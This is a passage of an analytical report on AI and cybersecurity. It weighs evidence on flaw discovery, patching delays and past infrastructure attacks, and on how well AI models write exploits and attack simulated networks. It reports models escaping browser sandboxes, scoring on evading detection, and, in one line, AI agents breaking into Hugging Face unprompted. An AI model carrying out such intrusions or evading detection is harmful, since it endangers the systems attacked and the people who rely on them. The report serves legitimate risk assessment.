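When α is above 1, a search method can find only a finite number of flaws, so a faster machine lets a software maker find them all, perhaps before release, but when α is below 1, the method never stops finding new ones. In the accompanying policy brief, Lohn and Jackson therefore advise funders to support faster search tools over more creative ones, since a creative tool could keep supplying attackers with flaws long after release.

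The mathematics does not fully support that advice, because the formula counts discoveries without tracking who makes them first or whether anyone repairs the flaws. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that no real program has infinitely many flaws, although they saw no sign that people were close to finding them all. If the number is finite, a creative searcher used by the software's maker could eventually push defenders past the halfway point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

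About 78% of flaws already have a fix when they are disclosed, and Lohn and Jackson's second calculation covers the rest. They combined past data on how long software makers took to write fixes, users took to install them, and attackers took to write exploits. The share of machines that were both unpatched and open to a working exploit peaked at 41% 55 days after disclosure, and was still 8.5% after a year.

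Most of the delay comes from installing fixes. In a one-page summary, CSET estimated that if AI wrote both exploits and fixes instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without AI. If users instead installed fixes five times faster, the peak number of exposed systems would fall by about a quarter, and the number exposed on day 100 would fall by about three quarters. (CSET calls the day-100 drop a decrease of "400 percent", which can only mean a fourfold reduction.) By this estimate, defenders lose ground if AI speeds up the writing of exploits and fixes equally but doesn't speed up installation.

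### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

Fixing flaws makes software safer only if it noticeably reduces the number left. Fixing forty serious flaws greatly improves a program that has fifty, but changes almost nothing in one that has fifty thousand, and there publishing the fixes gives attackers forty clues about how to attack machines that have not been updated.

In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether all the effort that specialists put into finding flaws did any good. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and reports it. The maker publishes a fix, and attackers use it to break into machines whose owners are slow to update, at a cost of C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same flaw. That attacker would exploit it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, and the public attacks would follow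 once somebody noticed. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that an attacker finds it independently. If secret attacks do half as much damage as public ones, p has to exceed 67%. If they do nine times as much damage, as they might if a state used the flaw against a power grid, 10% is enough.

Rescorla tried to estimate p from a US catalogue of flaws. If searching was using up the supply, discoveries in each version of a program should have become rarer as it aged. He sorted 1,391 flaws by the year programmers introduced them and found a clear decline in discoveries in only one of the four groups he tested. Even on the reading most favourable to searching, the supply would take years to halve (both 2.5 and 3.5 appear in the paper), and he could not rule out that there was no decline.

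Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested Rescorla's doubt on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. The project's records of every change let them date each flaw more accurately than he could. Of the 140 flaws found over seven and a half years, 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and they used a statistical model to estimate that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end. The decline was slow, however. Half of the reported old flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years. The study also replaced an estimate by Ozment (2005) that had made the decline look faster.

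Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching, so some of the fall may be due to people losing interest. But Shi, Zou and colleagues later followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and concluded in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that both became more secure. The evidence therefore favours the view that flaws are sparse in old code that capable people keep repairing. It applies much less to products that few people have ever examined, such as supermarket refrigeration controllers.

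### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's p is hard to measure because attackers do not publish what they know. When a critic on a mailing list objected that other people often found the same flaws he did, Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Two studies published in 2017 reached quite different answers.

In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that 15–20% were found again within a year.

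Both studies may be accurate for what they measured. People who report flaws in the same browser often use similar tools and look in similar places, so they should find many of the same flaws. A group that builds exploits for secret use has good reason to prefer flaws that nobody else is likely to find. The RAND figure is probably the better guide to what a well-funded attacker holds, although one group's collection may not resemble another's.

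Suppose an attacker has 100 zero-days. At the RAND rate, other people's discoveries would expose about 6 of them in the first year and 25 within five years. At 15–20% a year, they would expose 15 to 20 in the first year and 56 to 67 within five. At the low rate, a software maker can repair hundreds of flaws and still leave most of the attacker's collection usable, while at the high rate the attacker has to keep finding new flaws to stop the collection from shrinking.

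AI could raise these rediscovery rates. If software makers and independent researchers found flaws ten times as fast, still at random, the RAND rate would rise from 5.7% to about 44% a year, and the other estimate would rise to 80–89%. Rediscovery also makes embargoes riskier, so a high rate helps defenders only if they repair flaws quickly.

### The finite stock of old code

Writing for Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, Dontje (2026) argues in *There's only so much code* that the current surge in discovered flaws can happen only once. She attributes it to decades of neglected code being searched for the first time with tools this capable. Microsoft issued 975 advisories in September and 1,415 in October, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June. Dontje says most of the new discoveries are in old code from prominent products. She expects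 the numbers to level off and then fall once software makers have worked through this backlog and use AI to check new code as they write it.

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin argues that severe flaws tend to be superficial and are often easy to spot once somebody reads the right code with security in mind. If he is right, Mythos found many of the easy ones, later models will find fewer, and the backlog of serious flaws may run out fairly soon.

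Early signs are mixed. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a 9 November report in The Register that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that the flood of patches had peaked. Torvalds sees a great many patches, but Linux is one project with many experienced maintainers. Five days later, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, predicted a "vulnerability tsunami" within months, with too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Clinton may know more than Torvalds about coming models, but Anthropic also sells them.

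Even a clear fall in the number of patches would not prove that flaws were running out, because researchers might have moved on to other software or exhausted what one generation of models can find. A better test would be to search the same code again with a newer model, and something close to this has happened with Firefox. Mythos had already helped identify 271 flaws there when OpenAI said in November, according to NDTV, that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more of high severity. Some of these may have been in code that Mozilla added after the first search, but the result makes it unlikely that the backlog was nearly empty.

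### The transition, and new code

A long-term advantage for defenders does not protect hospitals in the meantime. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, two equally matched sides go through a period of greatest danger before reaching safety, and the formula does not give the length of that period. Chauvin expects defenders to win in the long run but also expects slow updates and old systems to leave people "acutely vulnerable for a while".

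Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, compared indicators of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences across the internet and concluded that defenders might be gaining momentum, especially in software security. But a rise in average security can leave many organisations behind. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines the balance between attackers and defenders at "trailing-edge organizations", where AI may strengthen attackers before it does much for defenders. A large browser maker can assign a team to search its code with the newest model, but a small water company has to wait for its suppliers to send fixes and then find somebody to install them.

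Governments are treating the transition as urgent. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told company boards to act within months rather than years, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, finding flaws is speeding up much faster than fixing them, and every change to the code has some chance of introducing a new problem. Hendrix and Faler describe outages in November at Microsoft, the US aviation authority, JPMorgan Chase and others that suggested rushed patching was breaking things.

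Programmers also keep writing new code. Shi and colleagues found that although OpenBSD and Firefox became safer with age, today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. If flaws enter a program at a steady rate, the number present at any time is roughly the number added each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. For example, a product that gains 120 flaws a year, each of which lasts two years before the maker removes it, contains about 240 at any time. If AI helped the maker find and fix each flaw within a month, the number would fall to 10. If programmers also used AI to write three times as much code, with as many mistakes per line, the number would settle at 30, and attackers would have about a month to find and exploit each new flaw before the maker fixed it.

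## The case that finding flaws is not what limits attackers

Finding more flaws leads to more damage only if attackers are short of them, and a number of security specialists doubt that they are. Criminals can already buy stolen passwords, trick employees and reuse exploits for flaws that companies have left unpatched for years. The specialists think attackers are limited instead by the work that follows a break-in, the risk of punishment, and often the lack of any reason to cause a disaster.

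Suppose, using invented figures, that a gang knows how to break into 500 companies a month but has enough people to carry out only 10 extortions. If an AI model doubles the number of companies it can enter, the gang still extorts 10. The number of attacks it completes is

min(companies it can enter, attacks it can carry out)

so flaws matter only when they set the smaller of the two numbers.

### The stages of a damaging attack

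An attack that interrupts an essential service usually involves six kinds of work. Vulnerability research helps most with entry.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | How much vulnerability research helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | A motive, and a machine within reach | A little, by making more machines worth trying |
| Entry | A password, a deceived employee or an exploit | A lot, if the other ways in fail |
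| Moving through the network | More passwords, higher access rights and a route to the important machines | Sometimes |
| Understanding the equipment | Knowledge of what each machine controls | A little |
| Causing the effect | Control of the right machines, and a way to delay repairs | Sometimes |
| Escaping consequences | A hidden identity, a safe country or a government's protection | Hardly at all |

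Jeremiah Grossman's *Mythos Preview vs VM Reality* (2026) made a detailed case for this view about three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. He divided a criminal attack for profit into nine steps and judged how much such models would help with each. He rated the help low for five steps and medium for the other four, including entry. Criminals already scan the internet automatically, find more exposed machines than they can profitably attack, and reuse a small set of exploits that work. If most attempts fail, they try more machines.

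Grossman's ratings are his own judgement, and his company sells a vulnerability scanner, so he has a commercial interest in how companies decide what to fix. His analysis also covers only criminals who want money. It has no step for learning how a power grid works, because extortion rarely requires that knowledge.

Underground markets offer some evidence that finding flaws is not what limits attackers. The security firm Rapid7 monitored 63 posts by sellers and other users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. Of these, 41 advertised access to computers or networks and only 14 concerned exploits, mostly for flaws that were already public. But the sample is small, a group with a valuable zero-day has good reason not to advertise it, and somebody selling access may have used an exploit to get it.

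### Three severe attacks without a new flaw at entry

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, reconstructs the attack from public information. It began with emailed Word and Excel files that prompted employees to enable macros, which are small programs inside a document. Agreeing installed the attackers' software. The analysts found "no observed exploit code". The intruders stole passwords and used them to reach the network that controlled the grid, which apparently required no second proof of identity. They had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months before they cut the power.

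They then used the distributors' own control software to open circuit breakers, disconnecting at least 27 substations. To delay repairs, they erased data on computers, disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with calls. The distributors switched to manual operation and restored power within hours.

The official US account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, also reports that people operated the breakers remotely. The companies believed the attackers had obtained genuine passwords beforehand to get in, but the US team relied on interviews and could not establish whether the emailed software had supplied them. CISA later added that the US government attributes the attack to Russian state actors.

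The outage was small by national standards. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) compared the 225,000 customers with a population of more than 40 million and noted that the power was off for less than ten hours. (One customer can be a whole household, so the number of people affected was probably higher.)

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. In the *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the company's chief executive told a House committee that an employee found a ransom note on an office system just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021. Colonial did not know how far the intruders had got, so it shut down the pipeline to keep their software from reaching the operational technology. All 5,500 miles were shut by 6:10 a.m. Panic buying and shortages followed, and the company began restarting its lines on the evening of 12 May.

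Blount believed the attackers got in through an old remote-access account that nobody was supposed to be using. According to Dark Reading, he told senators that the account required only a password, though a complicated one, and that Colonial still did not know how the attackers had obtained the password.

Change Healthcare, which processes payments and insurance claims for American health care, suffered the longest disruption of the three. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group, told the Senate that criminals used stolen credentials on 12 February 2024 to enter a portal for remote access to company desktops. The portal did not require a second proof of identity. They moved through the network, copied data and, nine days after entering, released ransomware. More than two months later, Change had not fully restored its services, according to a statement at a U.S. House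 of Representatives (2024) hearing. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) called the attack the most consequential in the history of US health care.

These attacks show that people can do severe harm without finding a new flaw, but not how often this happens. Other attacks have used new flaws, such as the Cl0p gang's use of a zero-day in MOVEit. Nobody publicly explained where Colonial's password came from, so it could have been stolen with an exploit used elsewhere. All three victims also lacked a basic protection, a second check at login. As more organisations add this check, stolen passwords will work less often and attackers will have more use for flaws.

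### Motive and deterrence

Most people who can break into a critical system don't want to wreck it. Criminals earn money from victims who can pay, and an attack that empties petrol stations attracts far more police attention than one on a furniture company. Fortune (2021) reported that the US Justice Department recovered most of Colonial's $4.4 million ransom within about a month. A spy service that shuts down a power grid loses a useful source of information, and its government risks sanctions or military retaliation. SANS and E-ISAC list the risk of discovery among the factors that might influence an attacker's choice of target, and a better way of finding flaws does not reduce that risk.

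Deterrence works only on attackers who expect to be caught and have something to lose. Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict in 2015. Deterrence did not prevent the attack on refrigeration in French supermarkets, which France blamed on Iran. Fear of punishment would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because nobody had decided to attack Hugging Face.

Rare motives matter more as the number of capable attackers grows. Suppose one capable attacker in a thousand wants to cause mass disruption. There would be two such people among 2,000 capable attackers, and 200 among 200,000. The argument from motive is therefore weaker if AI lets many new people carry out serious attacks than if it mainly makes existing attackers faster.

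### Knowledge of industrial processes

An intruder who takes over a water company's computer still has to work out which pump does what, which alarms will sound and how quickly staff can switch to manual control. In Ukraine, the three distributors used three different control systems, and the attackers had to learn all of them. They also wrote their own firmware (the software built into a device) to disable equipment at the substations. SANS and E-ISAC concluded with high confidence that the attackers had tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment. The analysts considered the attackers' long reconnaissance a greater strength than their tools.

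SANS divides an attack on industrial equipment into two stages. The attacker first breaks in and gathers information, then develops, tests and carries out an attack on the physical process. An attacker can complete the first stage and still be unable to cause a blackout. A model that finds flaws helps mainly with the first stage, although skill at reading unfamiliar software could also help an attacker write firmware.

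The need for industrial knowledge protects equipment better than it protects services. Colonial's attackers did not need to know anything about pipelines, because the company stopped the fuel itself. Change's attackers interrupted health care without touching any industrial equipment. The need for this knowledge gives good reason to doubt that a novice with a model could destroy a generator, but little reason to doubt that the same novice could stop a hospital from getting paid.

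### How raw counts can mislead defenders

If finding flaws is not what limits attackers, alarm about how many AI has found could lead defenders to fix the wrong ones. Cisco Talos (2026) illustrated this with the roughly 3,700 flaws newly catalogued in the first half of 2026 that scored at least 9 out of 10 for severity. A widely used forecasting system put the chance of exploitation below 5% for 95% of them. Only 32 had an estimated chance of 50% or more, and 25 of those were already on CISA's list of exploited flaws. A security team that worked by severity alone would spend most of its time on flaws that attackers were unlikely to use.

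If the roughly 3,500 low-probability flaws had an average 1% chance of being exploited, attackers would exploit about 35 of them, which is more than the total number of flaws in the high-probability group. A team can use the forecasts to decide what to repair first, but it can't safely ignore the rest.

Others doubted the counts themselves. Security blogger Jericho (2026) warned in *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* that models can invent flaws, so people have to check every claim. The caution was reasonable in April, but it does not apply to the Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber later helped find, because Mozilla itself rated them high severity. Christiaan Beek, who heads threat intelligence at Rapid7, accepts that discovery has risen sharply but objects that company boards often confuse it with exploitation. He said in the third quarter that exploitation had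 not risen in the same way.

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at detecting flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should spend more on resilience, such as testing hospitals' defences and paying people who report flaws, before restricting which models companies may release.

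They acknowledge, however, that the spread of internet worms upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that AI could do so again. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be "at real risk". They disagree with people who want to restrict models mostly about the remedy.

### When a stage that is not the limit becomes important

Attackers may have many ways into companies in general but none into the one they want. A criminal who finds that one hospital requires a second login check can move on to another victim, but a government that wants to shut down a particular power company cannot switch targets. It may need a new flaw to get in, so Grossman's evidence about criminals does not settle the question for states.

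The limit on attackers can also change. In the earlier example, the gang could enter 500 companies but had enough people for only 10 attacks. If AI agents did most of the work after the break-in and the gang could carry out 1,000 attacks, the limit would become the number of companies it could enter. A model that raised that number to 1,000 would then double the number of attacks.

Some evidence suggests that models can help with the later work. Anthropic traces Mythos Preview's skill with exploits to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which are also useful for reading a network's settings, finding passwords and planning a route to an important machine. Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Project Glasswing, as saying that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated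 attacks from start to finish. Graham has an interest in presenting his company's model as a breakthrough, but the institute ran the tests.

Grossman expects AI to speed up several of these stages but argues that it will not change what criminals do. Most of the attacks he describes take one to three days, though, and a gang that halved that time could attack twice as many companies with the same staff.

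Chauvin expected slow updates to leave people exposed for a while. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) write in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* that this could mean "a few years of constant hacks".

### Evidence that would separate the views

If a shortage of flaws has been holding attackers back, zero-days and newly published flaws should account for a growing share of severe break-ins as models improve. Gangs that used to rely on stolen passwords would probably start using their own zero-days, and attackers would probably break into well-protected organisations that used to keep them out. If flaws were already plentiful, exploits should get cheaper without much change in the number or kind of victims.

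The figures for the first nine months of 2026 fit the second account better. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) found that the number of new CVE entries grew by 105% in a year, while KEV entries grew by 37%, compared with 30% the year before. But KEV counts flaws, so a gang that used one exploit against ten times as many companies would not change the total. The list also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, which are the ones a careful state would try to carry out.

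Experiments in cyber ranges could separate the stages more directly. Researchers could give one group of attackers a working exploit for the first machine, another group AI help with everything after entry, and a comparison group neither. If the exploit barely increased the number of attackers who reached the final target, while help with the later stages increased it a lot, then finding flaws was not the main obstacle on that network.

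## How much AI models add to an attacker's vulnerability research

Uplift is how much an AI model adds to what a threat actor could do with existing tools. The direct way to measure it is to give two similar groups the same task and let only one group use the model. Most testers instead compare a model working alone with older models, which is easier. Their results show how quickly models have improved, but they are only indirect evidence of what a criminal gang or a spy service would gain.

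### Exploits for flaws in real software

The sharpest contrast between two models comes from tests on Firefox. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, and Mozilla fixed them in version 148. When Anthropic had the model try to write exploits for those flaws in version 147, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times in the same test and got partway to a working exploit in 29 more attempts. These figures count attempts, so several of the 181 exploits may target the same flaw.

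In this test, Mythos Preview did not have to find the flaws itself, and the researchers ran the JavaScript part without the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would also have had to escape. Mythos Preview could sometimes escape the sandbox too, and in one case it chained four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, where they must find flaws as well as exploit them. It grades the results on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once in about 7,000 runs. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten fully patched programs.

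University researchers have since built two harder tests. ExploitBench, from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Testers give a model the faulty version and the fix, and a program scores how far the model's exploit gets. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview could run code of its choice in the whole V8 process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this with the standard setup, although all of them could trigger the flaws. ExploitGym, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covers 898 repaired flaws. Models get two hours for each, with some of the software's defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17%) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (2%). Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, but the ExploitBench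 team checked the results and transcripts.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on one of these tests, ExploitBench, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to OpenAI figures cited in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The recent flaws may have been harder. The model may also have seen published exploits for the older ones during training. Carlini and colleagues noticed signs of this in another model, Mythos Preview, which referred to existing instructions for a few Linux flaws.

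A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has published. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, worked with OpenAI to test two OpenAI models on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no set way to succeed. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
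|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found several zero-days along the way, including one in a widely used database that let it run commands on the server. Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so people's predictions are a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. It is therefore also risky to assume that the elite challenges will remain unsolved for long.

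The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* disputes that recent models made a sudden jump and argues that their improvement follows long-term trends. The Firefox result is compatible with this, because an exploit takes many steps and all of them have to work. If an exploit takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will finish about 1% of its exploits. If steady improvement raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will finish about 36%. A developer that tracked only finished exploits would therefore see almost none for a long time, followed by a sudden increase.

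### What people checked behind the thousands of zero-days

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. Carlini and colleagues had started many copies of the model, each on a different file, with a short request to find a vulnerability. Another copy then judged whether each report was real and important, and Anthropic paid security contractors to check reports before it sent them to the software's makers. The contractors had reviewed only 198 reports by the time of the announcement. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly for 89% of those reports and were within one level for 98%.

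The estimate of thousands assumes that the remaining reports are about as good, but the 198 were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to the contractors first. Outsiders could check even less, because makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports. These will let anyone confirm later that it had those reports in April, but they cannot show whether the reports are correct.

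Most of the flaws are probably real. The researchers concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, which an automatic tool can confirm, and all 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had earlier reported in Firefox were genuine. Mozilla's response to Mythos Preview is stronger evidence, since a software maker has little reason to fix code that isn't broken. According to Anthropic's marketing page *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, a single Firefox release fixed the 271 flaws already mentioned, more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average.

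A real flaw may still be of little use to an attacker. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, but Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily turn it into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' machines separate, but failed to write an exploit for it.

The cost of the searches shows more about how much AI helps an attacker than the number of flaws does. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, one of the most carefully checked systems in the world, cost less than $20,000 in total. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let a stranger crash machines over the network, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. An attacker should therefore expect to pay for the whole search, which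 most criminal groups could afford.

### Complete attacks on simulated networks

An attacker with a working exploit still has to use it, move through a network and reach something valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a cyber range called The Last Ones to measure how well models can do this. The range simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test the initial break-in.

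AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10, though AISI later counted 3 of 10.

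Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be luck, but a real difference is more plausible because the newer version also finished a second range, built around industrial equipment, that no earlier model had finished.

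In The Last Ones, the network has no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the builders included a route to the end. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The new range has stronger security and no planted attack route. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had solved the range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours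 and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

The result is a little less impressive than AISI intended, because a faulty router setting gave the models early access to internal systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore started "from a position of assumed compromise", though without any login credentials. The range's machines had automatic protection, but no security team was watching. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.

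Staying hidden may be harder for these models than getting in. In Irregular's smaller exercises, Astra averaged 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading Zero Energy as proof that a model could get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help.

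### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress with a single number, the length of cyber task that a model can complete. It estimates how long an expert would take over each task in a collection, records how often models solve it, and calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the answer was 16 minutes. If the length doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown from H₀ to

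H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The revision raised the implied growth per year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up further.

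Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In Lyptus's tests, the best models of early 2026 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert about three hours. That is much longer than Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, partly because the models were newer and partly because the 16-minute figure is for an 80% success rate, which is a harder standard.

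The direction of the trend is more certain than its rate. AISI timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can no longer use the collection to find where the newest models begin to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which keeps results comparable over time but understates what a model can do with more tokens. But the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out of the calculation.

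The longest task in AISI's collection would take an expert 12 hours, so a trend measured on these tasks may not hold for the months-long search for a zero-day. The zero-days that Mythos Preview and Astra found are better evidence that models can now do some of that work.

### What a model does alone and what it adds to a person

How much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could already do, as well as on the model's success rate when it works alone. Suppose that a model working alone solves some task in 60% of attempts. A novice who could never have solved it gains up to 60 percentage points just by running the model, as long as the novice can get the same model and set it up as well as the testers did. A specialist who would have succeeded 90% of the time anyway can gain at most 10 points, but may work much faster, by finishing in a day instead of three weeks or by working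 on fifty targets at once. A specialist who notices when the model is stuck may also solve problems that neither could solve alone.

The evidence about novices is thin. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and by the next morning it had written a working exploit. This shows that it can happen, but Carlini and colleagues do not say how many engineers tried and failed, and engineers at an AI company are unusually well placed to use a model effectively. An ordinary criminal would also have needed access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners.

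There are signs that models save experts time and occasionally contribute ideas. Mythos Preview turned publicly known Linux flaws into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, in less than a day and for under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues say this kind of work has usually taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw, but they did not time anyone doing the same job. Mythos Preview also exploited a V8 flaw using an approach that Seunghyun Lee, one of the creators of ExploitBench, had privately discussed with another specialist and that they had dismissed as too complex.

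In 2024, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model helped people attack computer systems. It recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experienced in such attacks. Everyone first attempted a simulated attack with the internet but no model, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Llama 3 was so much weaker than the models of 2026 that the result is weak evidence about them. Everyone also used the model second, so practice or tiredness could have changed the scores.

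None of these tests measured real attackers. Meta's volunteers were employees who did not have to choose a victim or avoid the police, and the tests of Mythos Preview and Astra involved no attacker. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models that solved Zero Energy could help a person. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so an attacker with an ordinary OpenAI account would get less help than the results suggest, unless they got around the refusals.

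### How soon other attackers get the same skill

Users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so it matters how far these models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and put the gap at 4 to 7 months. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

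The size of the gap depends on the test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older on the short tasks. In The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then, so DeepSeek's model was more than seven months behind on long attacks.

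Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, in July 2026. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, which puts Kimi K3 about five months behind on this range.

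Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. It achieved full code execution for none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the same weakness on real software, where the model made progress on several challenges but completed none. So in mid-2026, a gang with an open-weight model could automate much of an attack on a poorly defended network but would have struggled to write its own browser exploits.

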